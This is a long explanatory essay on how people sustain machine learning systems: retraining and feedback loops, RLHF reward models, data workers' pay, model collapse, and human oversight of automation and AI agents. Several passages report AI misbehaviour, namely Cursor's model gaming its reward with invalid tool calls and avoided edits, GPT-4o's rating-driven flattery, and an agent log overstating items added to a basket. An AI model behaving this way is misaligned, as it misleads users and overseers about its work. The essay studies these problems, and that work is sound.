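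Google engineers had recommended more selective checks some years earlier in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015). They suggested comparing how often a model predicts an outcome with how often the outcome occurs. This comparison would reveal the problem with the fraud filter above, which raises 1.35 alarms per fraud when fraud is common and 5.85 when it is rare. They also recommended limiting a system's actions, such as how many messages it may mark as spam, and alerting staff when it reaches a limit.

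Much of the debt that Sculley and colleagues describe lies outside the model. They estimated that a mature system might be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% code that connects it to everything else. Even correcting an error in another system can make a model less accurate. Suppose a supplier's address-checking score has always been ten points too high, and a bank's fraud filter has learned to allow for this. If the supplier corrects the score without telling the bank, the filter's predictions get worse. The paper reports experience at one company rather than measurements, but later failures are consistent with it.

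One of these happened at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites. Cloudflare uses a model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model depends on a file of traits, which software refreshes every few minutes. ThousandEyes, which monitors networks, explains that the file needs frequent updates because bots keep changing to avoid detection. Plushcap's *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, a summary of the company's own account, says that a change to database permissions doubled the file's size. The software that read the file couldn't handle the larger size and failed across Cloudflare's network. Staff at first suspected an attack, then found the cause and restored an earlier file.

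The automation that kept Cloudflare's model current also delivered the faulty file. A person had to recognise that the file was the cause, but a simple program could have rejected a file that was too big. Sculley and colleagues thought it risky to rely on people to answer urgent alerts and recommended automatic responses where possible. Rollback is one of the easier responses to automate, as long as engineers have kept a working old version and chosen a measure that shows when to roll back.

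### Learning from one's own selections

Automatic updating has a deeper weakness when a model's decisions determine which outcomes it can learn from. A lender sees whether its borrowers repay but never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Suppose 20% of a lender's self-employed borrowers defaulted in a recession, so its model now refuses all self-employed applicants. The economy recovers, and only 6% of them would default today, well below the lender's limit of 10%. But none of them gets a loan, so none of their repayments enters the data. The lender can retrain the model every night without correcting the mistake. Its tests won't reveal the mistake either, because they also use records of approved loans.

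The lender could break this circle with a random trial. If 1,000 self-employed people apply each month, it could approve 50 of them at random. Three defaults among the first 50 would suggest a default rate of 6%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 17%. Five months of these approvals would produce 250 borrowers, and 15 defaults among them would narrow the range to about 3% to 10%. The lender would have to wait for the loans to end and bear the cost of the defaults. Someone would also have to decide whether it was fair to lend to people the model predicted would default.

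A recommender can get stuck in the same way. Suppose 10% of users would click on video A and 15% on video B. The system shows each video 40 times and happens to get five clicks on A and three on B, so it estimates their rates at 12.5% and 7.5%. B would get three or fewer clicks about one time in eight. If the system now shows only A, its estimate for A will fall towards the true 10%, but its estimate for B will stay at 7.5%. It will keep showing the worse video, however often software retrains it. Showing B another thousand times would probably yield about 150 clicks and correct the error.

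Sculley and colleagues call this a direct feedback loop. They write that the correct solution in theory is a *bandit algorithm*, which balances showing the apparent favourite with trying the alternatives. Such algorithms may not cope with the enormous number of choices in a real system, so Sculley and colleagues suggest making some choices at random or protecting part of the data from the model's influence. They also warn of hidden loops between separate systems. For example, the trading models of two investment companies can affect each other through the market, and neither company can prevent this by randomising its own trades.

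Some companies now build randomized trials into how they train their models. *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025) describes a model at Snap, which owns Snapchat, that estimates how differently users respond to a change in the app. Software updates the model each week with data from recently completed experiments, which include control groups. Older experiments seem to be of limited use. When the developers accepted experiments up to 180 days old instead of 90, a score for how well the model ranked users by their response fell from 0.53 to 0.43, though the error margins overlap slightly.

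Another remedy is to collect labels that don't depend on what users click or report. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a test of a new filter meant to remove outdated items. Too few users reported such items to show whether the filter worked, so for four weeks the developers obtained ratings of items sampled from both sides of an A/B test. Of the items the filter had promoted, 4.33% were out of date, compared with 11.24% of those it had demoted.

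### When updating works without help

In many systems, automatic updating handles ordinary drift well. Several of the engineers in the study by Shankar and colleagues said that frequent retraining had solved the problem of gradual change. One couldn't think of an example when asked about trouble from natural drift. These engineers worried more about missing or corrupted data. Shopee's old ranking model had been continually updated for over six months when a new model replaced it, although engineers may have repaired the surrounding software many times in that period.

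Sadeghian and colleagues provide the strongest experimental evidence, though they expected a different result. They designed a cautious policy that retrains a model only if it has detected drift, has enough labelled data and has measured a real decline in performance. Otherwise it issues an alert or carries on. It tests each new model on a small share of cases and restores the old one if the new one does badly or the data look corrupted. They compared this policy with six simpler ones on 13 data streams, eight real and five partly artificial, and predicted that it would never do meaningfully worse.

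The prediction failed. When the penalty for retraining was no greater than that for a single wrong prediction, policies that retrained often did best, and removing the trial stage, and with it the rollbacks, improved the cautious policy on 11 of the 13 streams. Simpler retraining policies won even on a stream with corrupted data that the researchers had designed to show the value of rollback. When the penalty for retraining was higher, the cautious policy beat three of its main rivals at once on four streams, but only within a limited range of penalties. Frequent retraining probably worked well because it soon replaced bad models with better ones.

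However, the experiment left out much of what people contribute. It only logged alerts, so nobody investigated their causes. It also counted every wrong prediction equally, although a bank may lose far more from one large fraud than from a hundred small errors. The labels came from recorded data, so outcomes were available whatever a policy chose, whereas a lender doesn't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The results support automatic retraining where it takes few resources and where true outcomes keep arriving regardless of the model's output.

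Even outcomes that arrive quickly are of limited use if they don't measure what people want. According to Daily Dose of DS, Cursor, which makes software for programmers, described in March 2026 a method for updating its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that software converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely, and tests the new version before release. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These are the company's own figures, without error margins, but they suggest that a language model can improve from feedback that arrives within an hour.

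Cursor's staff still had to correct the rewards. The training process originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool. Invalid commands therefore carried no penalty, and the model began to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail. In another case, it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Staff noticed through monitoring that it was making fewer edits, and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that rewards are harder to exploit when they come from real users than from simulated tests. That may be true, but here the users' reactions corrected the model only after staff changed how the software scored those reactions.

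OpenAI had a similar problem with a 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Staff approved the update as a single release, so it was not continuous or automatic, but it shows how even plentiful feedback can mislead a company. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the model's tendency to flatter and agree with users. Results from its standard tests looked good, and users in its A/B test seemed to like the new version. The Decoder reports that some experts had raised concerns about how the model communicated, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the good results. It withdrew the update after three days.

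## The human judgments that models are trained on

Language models learn from people's judgments in several forms. These include text that people wrote for other readers, answers they wrote as examples, their choices between two of a model's answers, and thumbs-up ratings like those that helped make ChatGPT flattering. A finished model can answer questions without these people, but it is harder to say whether it could do without them permanently.

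### From written text to a reward

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. People wrote that text for other purposes, such as explaining recipes or arguing about football, but the model learns from their choice of words. A model trained only this way may respond to a question with more questions, because people often write questions in lists.

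Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explain how OpenAI turned such a model, GPT-3, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors who had done well in a screening test, and used their work in three steps:

1. **Demonstrations.** Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
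2. **Comparisons.** For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answers people would prefer.
3. **Training against the reward.** The model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and software adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step needed no new human labels.

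Ranking saves time because four answers give six pairs to compare, and nine give 36. The reward model assigns each answer a number, *r*, and a formula converts the difference between two rewards into a probability:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. Suppose a user asks how to remove a wine stain. Answer A gives clear steps and has a reward of 2, while answer B rambles and has a reward of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A. Equal rewards would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give 95%. Adding ten to both rewards would not change the probability, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

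Training fits the rewards to people's choices. If the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a contractor will choose A, and the contractor does, the penalty is −log(0.73), or about 0.31. If the contractor chooses B, the penalty is −log(0.27), or about 1.31. Software adjusts the reward model to reduce the average penalty. If 73 out of 100 people chose A, the average penalty for this pair would be lowest when A's reward is about 1 higher than B's.

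The reward measures how consistently people choose an answer, which may differ from how much the choice matters. The reward model will learn to penalise a spelling mistake heavily if everyone notices it, but may learn to reward an answer that contains a wrong dose of medicine if most people miss the error.

A reward model can also incorrectly score answers that are very different from those it was trained on. OpenAI therefore lowered the reward when the new model was much more likely to produce an answer than the model trained on demonstrations was.

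The contractors' work improved the model so much that people preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the contractors agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the choices of contractors whose work they had not been trained on, so the preferences carried over to similar people. Ouyang and colleagues note that the process fitted GPT-3 to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

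### Judgments that last and judgments that go out of date

After training, InstructGPT could answer just as well without the 40 contractors whose judgments it was trained on, because its parameters already stored the effects of those judgments. A robotaxi, by contrast, needs new advice from a remote helper each time it gets stuck.

The withdrawal test gives a different result if the function is to keep a chatbot up to date. The model then needs new text about new laws and products, as any learned model does when the world changes. If the function is to improve the chatbot, it may also need new comparisons. Suppose contractors compared answers full of obvious mistakes, and the improved model makes only subtle ones. The old reward model has learned little about how to tell the new answers apart. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the process by collecting comparisons of the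 latest model's answers, fitting a new reward model to them and training the chatbot again.

Difficult questions also stop being useful for training once models can reliably solve them. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article on what doctors and lawyers earn by training AI, describes Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for the data company Surge AI. He devises problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then sees the latest ChatGPT solve them in half an hour. If a model solves a problem on every attempt, all its answers receive the same reward, which gives no basis for favouring one over another in training. The models retain what they learned from Grechuk's earlier work, but his employer needs harder problems from him.

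### Who supplies the judgments

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who do this work. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, puts the number who train the largest developers' models at "likely tens of thousands". Between April and July 2025, the two organisations surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. One of them, Kirn Gill II, rates Google's search results through a contractor, Telus, ranking the output of two versions of the search algorithm side by side. Others write example answers, label data, or try to provoke a model into harmful replies.

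The workers' median pay was $15 an hour, for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. The organisations recruited respondents through social media and workers' networks, so these figures may not hold for the whole country.

ICCR, a coalition of investors that campaigns on corporate responsibility, reports that many data workers on online platforms in poorer countries earn as little as $2 an hour. Anthropic told the news agency AFP that it requires pay of at least $16 an hour for data labellers, $1 more than the median in the American survey.

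Developers also pay for professional expertise. Mercor, a San Francisco company that supplies experts to OpenAI and other developers, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Dagens PS gives Mercor's average rate as $111 an hour and its advertised range for lawyers as $60 to $150. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports a much higher advertised rate, but an advertised maximum doesn't show what most lawyers earn.

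If 30,000 people share $28 million a week, each receives about $930 on average. At $111 an hour, that is a little over eight hours' work. For many of these experts, training AI must be a part-time or irregular job.

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 Chinese article from 凤凰网, follows a writer called Katya, who lost her marketing work to AI and then joined a Mercor project. Several hundred people on the project wrote questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for a good answer. Each task took hours. No one told Katya which company's model she was training. The project stopped two days after she began, and a manager later told the workers it was cancelled.

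Other workers say their terms have worsened. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert says that a client cut the time allowed for each task and that she was not paid for tasks that ran over. Nolan, in *An Existential Threat to Organized Labor's Ability to Help People*, cites workers whose pay for the same tasks fell from $30 an hour to $16.

These conditions probably affect the models as well as the workers. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they had too little training for. More than half of those with an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short for accurate work. A rater who has no time to check a fact may choose the more fluent answer, and the reward model will learn to favour fluency.

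### Services in which people do part of the task

In some services, people's judgments are part of the product each time a customer uses it. Amazon's Just Walk Out technology lets shoppers take goods from a shelf and leave without stopping at a till. Cameras and sensors record what shoppers take, and shoppers receive a receipt by email.

The Information, quoted by Retail Insight Network, reported that in mid-May 2022 Amazon's cashier-free system needed about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales. Amazon's target was between 20 and 50. The deeplearning.ai article *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* adds that more than 1,000 remote employees labelled video for training and reviewed cases where the system had failed.

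Some later accounts suggested that people in India were watching shoppers move around the shops. Amazon called reports of reviewers "watching from afar" erroneous, according to *Amazon denies ‘Just Walk Out’ tech relies on humans watching on CCTV*. In a statement quoted in Outsource Accelerator's *Amazon’s checkout system relies on Indian workers for human review*, the company said staff might validate "a small minority of shopping visits" when its software could not determine a purchase with complete confidence. Retail Tech Innovation Hub's *Amazon hits back at media reports that its Just Walk Out technology* quotes Amazon's argument that human reviewers are common in AI systems where accuracy is highly valued.

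If each review covered a different sale, 700 reviews per 1,000 sales couldn't have come from a small minority of visits. But a difficult sale might have needed several reviews, and the review rate could have fallen between 2022 and Amazon's statement in April 2024. Both accounts agree that people checked some purchases after the software couldn't settle them.

The employees' two jobs give different results under the withdrawal test. If the employees who labelled training video stopped work, the shops could continue with the existing model. If the reviewers stopped, shoppers could still walk out, but some of their bills would be late or wrong. A reviewer is in the loop for any bill that has to wait for their review, even if the shopper has already left.

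Reviewers' corrections can become training data, which can gradually reduce the need for their work. AWU-CWA and TechEquity make this point about "AI fauxtomation", their term for workers carrying out central functions of a supposedly automatic service. At Amazon, the automation improved more slowly than the company expected.

Amazon later removed Just Walk Out from its Fresh grocery shops but continued to license it to other retailers. Retail Insight Network attributes the removal to how much labelling the system needed. Amazon says the system is better suited to quick purchases of a few items, because people with a full trolley want to see what they are spending.

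### When models learn from their own output

Language models now write some of the text that developers collect to train new models. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that when each model learns from the output of the one before, the models lose rare cases and variety, an effect known as *model collapse*. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error that accumulate: a finite sample omits some cases, a model may be too simple to represent the data, and training may not find the best version of the model.

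The effect of finite samples is easiest to see with a normal distribution, or bell curve. Suppose it has mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the average squared distance from the mean. A program draws *n* numbers from it and fits a new bell curve by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. The new mean is the average of the numbers, *m*, and the new variance is their average squared distance from *m*.

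The numbers lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the new variance tends to be too small. For any sample,

sum of (*x* − *μ*)² = sum of (*x* − *m*)² + *n*(*m* − *μ*)²

The left side has an expected value of *nσ*². The last term has an expected value of *σ*², because the average of *n* numbers has variance *σ*²/*n*. The sum of squared distances from *m* must therefore have an expected value of (*n* − 1)*σ*². Dividing by *n* gives

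expected new variance = (1 − 1/*n*)*σ*²

If the program draws *n* numbers from the new curve and fits another, the expected variance shrinks by the same factor again. After *k* rounds it is (1 − 1/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>*σ*². With *n* = 100, the expected variance after 100 rounds is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, of the original. A typical run keeps only about 13%, and the average is higher because a few runs have unusually high variance.

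Larger samples slow the loss. With 10,000 numbers in each round, 99% of the expected variance would remain after 100 rounds. Rare facts are easier to lose. If a fact appears in one document in 20,000, about 61% of samples of 10,000 documents will omit it, and a model trained only on one of those samples can't pass it on.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that developers don't have to discard the original data. They studied models trained on everything collected so far, with each model's output added to the original data, and found that the error stayed bounded. A simplified case of fitting a line to data shows why. Suppose every round adds an equal amount of data, with a new random error of average squared size 1. If the new data replace the old, the errors accumulate in full, and the expected squared error after 100 rounds is 100. If the program keeps all the data, the batch added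 in round *k* makes up only 1/*k* of the total, so its error shifts the line by only 1/*k* as much. The expected squared error is then

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/10,000 ≈ 1.63

This sum never exceeds about 1.64, however many rounds follow. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves a stronger version for linear regression, the standard method for fitting lines. With probability one, the error grows without limit when new data replace old, but the expected error remains bounded when all data are kept.

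Researchers still disagree about how much this helps. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites studies in which accumulating data prevents the error from growing without limit, but also cites others that find collapse in mixtures of real and synthetic data or argue that accumulation only delays it. Researchers may disagree partly because they define collapse differently. In the example above, the error does not grow without limit, but after 100 rounds it is 63% higher than after the first.

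Adding new human data also helps, if there is enough of it. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) tests diffusion models, which are used to generate images. When only 10% of the data in each round was new and real, the models' output moved progressively further from the true distribution. No single percentage is safe in every case. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), stability also depends on how good the first model was and how the amount of training data changes.

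These results give developers a reason to keep the human text they have, though they don't mean that developers must avoid synthetic text. Developers need to store the human text only once, but *ForTIFAI* (2025) gives a separate reason to collect more. It argues that new real data are the main reason for training a new model. For example, even a perfectly preserved archive from 2024 wouldn't contain the laws passed in 2026.

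### Whether machines can supply the judgments

A model that learns from its own output can improve if something outside it separates good output from bad. Developers have several ways to make that separation without asking a person to judge every answer, but each still requires some human work.

| Method | What people supply once | What people may need to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play in games | The rules and the learning program | Nothing, unless the rules change |
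| Rewards from a program or proof checker | The checker | Problems, and tests of what users want |
| AI feedback | The text and training behind the AI judge | The principles, and checks on its judgments |
| Self-generated tasks | A pretrained model and a way to check answers | Checks that the tasks are still useful |

Self-play goes furthest in removing human judgment from training. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without examples of human games. The rules determined who won each game, and training made the winner's kind of play more likely, so nobody had to judge individual moves. This works because winning is the only aim and a program can recognise it, whereas no such rule can determine whether an advertisement is witty.

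Programming has some of the same advantages. A developer can ask a model for 100 versions of a function that sorts numbers, test them and reward those that pass. The tests provide information from outside the model, so training on the successful versions can improve it. But if the tests contain only three lists, a function that just stores the three correct answers will also pass. Proof checkers are stricter because they verify every logical step, but someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

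Katya's list of criteria was an attempt to bring checkable rewards to other kinds of work. A doctor might write ten criteria for an answer about chest pain, such as telling the patient to call an ambulance. A second model can then check thousands of answers against them, so the doctor doesn't have to judge each one. According to 凤凰网, AI companies have paid billions of dollars for such standards, because few activities outside software provide clear feedback. Different questions need different criteria, though, so people have to keep writing them.

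In AI feedback, a model that follows written principles replaces the human contractor who compares answers. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers using such principles, then trained it on the revised versions. Next, they had a model choose the less harmful of two answers and used its choices to train a reward model, as human choices had been used for InstructGPT. Anthropic still used human comparisons to teach helpfulness.

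A short set of principles can replace many individual judgments, but it leaves the AI judge much to decide. "Choose the less harmful answer" doesn't settle how much to tell a worried parent about a medicine, so the judge has to rely on what it learned from human text and earlier training. Its mistakes may also be more consistent than those of 40 contractors, whose individual errors can partly cancel out. People therefore need to compare a sample of its choices with their own, especially when the model starts to handle new subjects.

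*Absolute Zero* (2025) also stops relying on people to choose the training problems. A language model invents small programming tasks and then tries to solve them. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, with one part missing. For example, if the program doubles a number and adds one, the model might have to predict the output for 3, find an input that gives 7, or write the program after seeing several pairs of inputs and outputs. Software runs the code to check that each task is valid and each solution is correct. The model gets a higher reward for inventing tasks that it can solve only sometimes, which trains it to keep them difficult.

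Despite the paper's title, the method starts with a model pretrained on human text. Its developers also chose the three kinds of task and the software that checks them. Training can then continue without new human examples, which does reduce the work people have to do. The method is less useful for tasks whose answers a computer can't check by running code.

*R-Zero* (2025) extends the idea to mathematical questions without such a check. One copy of a model writes questions, another answers each question several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If the model makes the same mistake in six out of ten attempts, training rewards the mistake. In the paper's experiments, fewer of these majority answers were right in later rounds, as the questions became harder.

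Mercor's business selling expert judgment is growing, which suggests that such methods are not already replacing that judgment overall. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* reports the Mercor chief executive's claim of $250 million in gross sales in the latest month, with more than twice as many customers as a year earlier. He also argues, in PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026), that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and some of the sales are for testing models rather than training them.

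Mercor is also preparing for customers to need less human feedback. In July 2026 it announced that it was buying Deeptune, a start-up that builds simulated software in which models can practise tasks. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, adds that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so it could gain a lot by selling training that needs fewer of them.

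## Supervision by people who no longer operate the system

A supervisor has to be present while a system runs, whereas the contractors who trained InstructGPT finished their work before anyone used the model. The supervisor must notice when the system fails and take over in time, but may have little else to do for hours. Safety drivers in test cars do this job, as do pilots flying on autopilot and programmers who let an AI agent work on their computers. Companies and lawmakers often rely on these supervisors to catch any mistakes the system makes, which is harder than it looks.

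### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Her central argument has four steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which are mostly the routine ones.
2. They leave the operator with the rest. This usually means watching the automation and taking over when it can't cope.
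3. People keep their skills by using them. An operator who only watches gets little practice, and also has a poorer idea of what the plant is doing at any moment.
4. When the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the task needs more skill than ordinary running did.

Automation therefore leaves people with the hardest cases and removes the practice they need for them.

Watching a system is also difficult in itself. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks.

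Automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a boiler gradually loses power, a thermostat runs it longer and the house stays at 20 °C. The resident may not discover the problem until the coldest night of the year, when the boiler runs constantly and the house still gets cold.

Bainbridge noticed that many supervisors of her time had learned their skills running plants by hand, which their successors would never do. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, might need the greatest investment in training.

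Her argument is compatible with automation making a plant safer. Suppose operators deal with 1,000 faults a year by hand and mishandle 2% of them, or 20. New automation then deals correctly with 990 and leaves the operators the ten hardest. Even if they are so out of practice that they mishandle half of these, that is five a year instead of 20. The danger is that managers will plan for too few failures. A manager who assumed that operators would still mishandle only 2% of the faults they handle would expect one failure every five years.

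### Losing track of the situation

The *out-of-the-loop performance problem* is that people who have been supervising automation do worse when they have to take over than people who were doing the task themselves. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested it in a 1995 experiment. Participants made decisions in a car-navigation task with varying help from an expert system, a program that applies rules based on experts' knowledge. There were five arrangements:

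- the participant decided alone
- the program gave advice
- the program made a choice and acted if the participant agreed
- the program acted unless the participant objected
- the program decided everything

When the program then failed, participants had to decide for themselves. They took longer after full automation than after working by hand, and partial automation reduced the problem. They also understood the situation less well after full automation, though they had taken in the basic facts. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working with information to passively receiving it.

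The effect appeared within a laboratory session, so it can't have come from skills fading over the years. Someone can be able to do a task and still need time to work out what is going on. In the experiment, this appeared mainly as a delay. A few seconds' delay doesn't matter when choosing a route, but it does when avoiding a lorry.

In 2019, Natasha Merat and colleagues defined whether a driver is in the loop by attention as well as physical control. A driver is in the loop when physically controlling the car and monitoring the road, and on the loop when only monitoring. A driver who isn't monitoring is out of the loop, even with their hands on the wheel.

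By Merat and colleagues' definition, someone who steers while daydreaming is out of the loop, but a control engineer would put the same driver in the loop because the car can't follow the road without them. The engineer's definition helps identify who has to act, but a company can't use it alone to judge whether its safety drivers could take over in the next two seconds.

### Whether skills fade

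Some of the few measurements of people's skill after they start working with AI come from doctors. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The doctor still operates the camera, so this is not pure supervision, but researchers can compare how well the same doctors perform without AI before and after they have used it.

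According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a kind of precancerous growth, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. The plausible range for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The researchers did not assign procedures at random, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall.

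A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures in the first phase and 27.2% in the last. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their detection rate in the last phase was about the same as in the first.

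The Norwegian result makes a large and general loss of skill less likely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. For the experienced doctors, a fall to about 23% would still be within the margin of error. The studies also counted different kinds of growth. In Poland, the doctors performed procedures without AI while their centres were using it routinely, whereas in Norway researchers had taken it away. Doctors who expect help most of the time may look less carefully when they don't have it, even if they haven't lost any skill.

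### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents often ask the user's permission before they run a command or change a file, which puts the user in the loop for that action. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this kind of oversight wears out the people who provide it. Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment. It cites the Polish colonoscopy study as evidence of fading skills but does not cite the Norwegian trial.

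A main concern is *approval fatigue*, in which people who receive many requests stop looking closely at what they approve. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a session and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who spends ten seconds reading each request will spend about 33 minutes per session, and an average of nearly three hours for every dangerous request. A user who always clicks "yes" saves all that time and is right 99.9% of the time.

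Many users seem to have decided that reviewing every request from an agent isn't worth the effort. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the request didn't contain enough information for a sensible decision. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any commands.

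In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on reviewing requests for approval because of time pressure, tiredness or too much information. A company that interprets their repeated approvals as growing trust may therefore be mistaken.

People who approve an agent's actions automatically may still be supervising it. In usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved actions automatically more often than beginners did, but also interrupted the agent more often. They had moved from approving individual actions (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop). This may be a better use of their attention if they interrupt the agent before it does damage.

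### What reviewers catch

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a loss of vigilance in the records of public software projects. Their data cover 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025 and 400 people who each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code in their last tenth of reviews than in their first.

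Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers got used to approving. But reviewers also have less to comment on when code contains fewer mistakes. The researchers had no measure of the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the year, so the reviewers may have been right to approve more.

Some of the evidence favours habit. Approval rose with each reviewer's own experience. Once the researchers allowed for that experience, approval hardly rose with the calendar date. If better agents were the cause, approval should have risen over time among new and experienced reviewers alike. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. Even in their last tenth of reviews, however, they approved only 42% of the agents' changes, so they seem to have become readier to approve the agents' work without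 giving up scrutiny.

Experiments can measure mistakes directly because the researchers know the right answers. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies with 12 people in each. In the first, employees of a large technology company supervised an agent that used a web browser, with three tasks running at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems, the results were:

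| Task | Attempts with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Put a particular pizza in an online basket | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The participants could read the agent's plan, follow its actions and take over at any time. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items as added and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two.

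The researchers then designed a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's method seemed reasonable. Twelve people are too few for precise estimates, but the result suggests that designers can be misled if they judge a display by how quickly or confidently people use it.

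Even experienced programmers take shortcuts when checking an agent's work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Some took passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. But the developers also restricted agents before starting them, planned with them, monitored them as they ran and reviewed the results. A restriction set in advance, such as denying the agent access to customer records, still works when the developer is tired.

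Poor supervision can also affect later models. Mitchell and colleagues point out that if developers treat users' approvals as signs of success and train on them, an agent may learn to write confident summaries that tired people approve quickly. They don't show that this has happened, but the flattering version of ChatGPT suggests that it could, since OpenAI had trained that model partly on users' ratings.

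### How to keep a supervisor useful

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the software and the job. The software could prompt users to write down their own view before it shows the agent's recommendation, so that they don't simply adopt the agent's view. It could also group related actions into one review and leave simple checks to a program. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate staff between tasks, and have people regularly do the work without AI. Bainbridge had likewise recommended practice, on the real plant or in a simulator.

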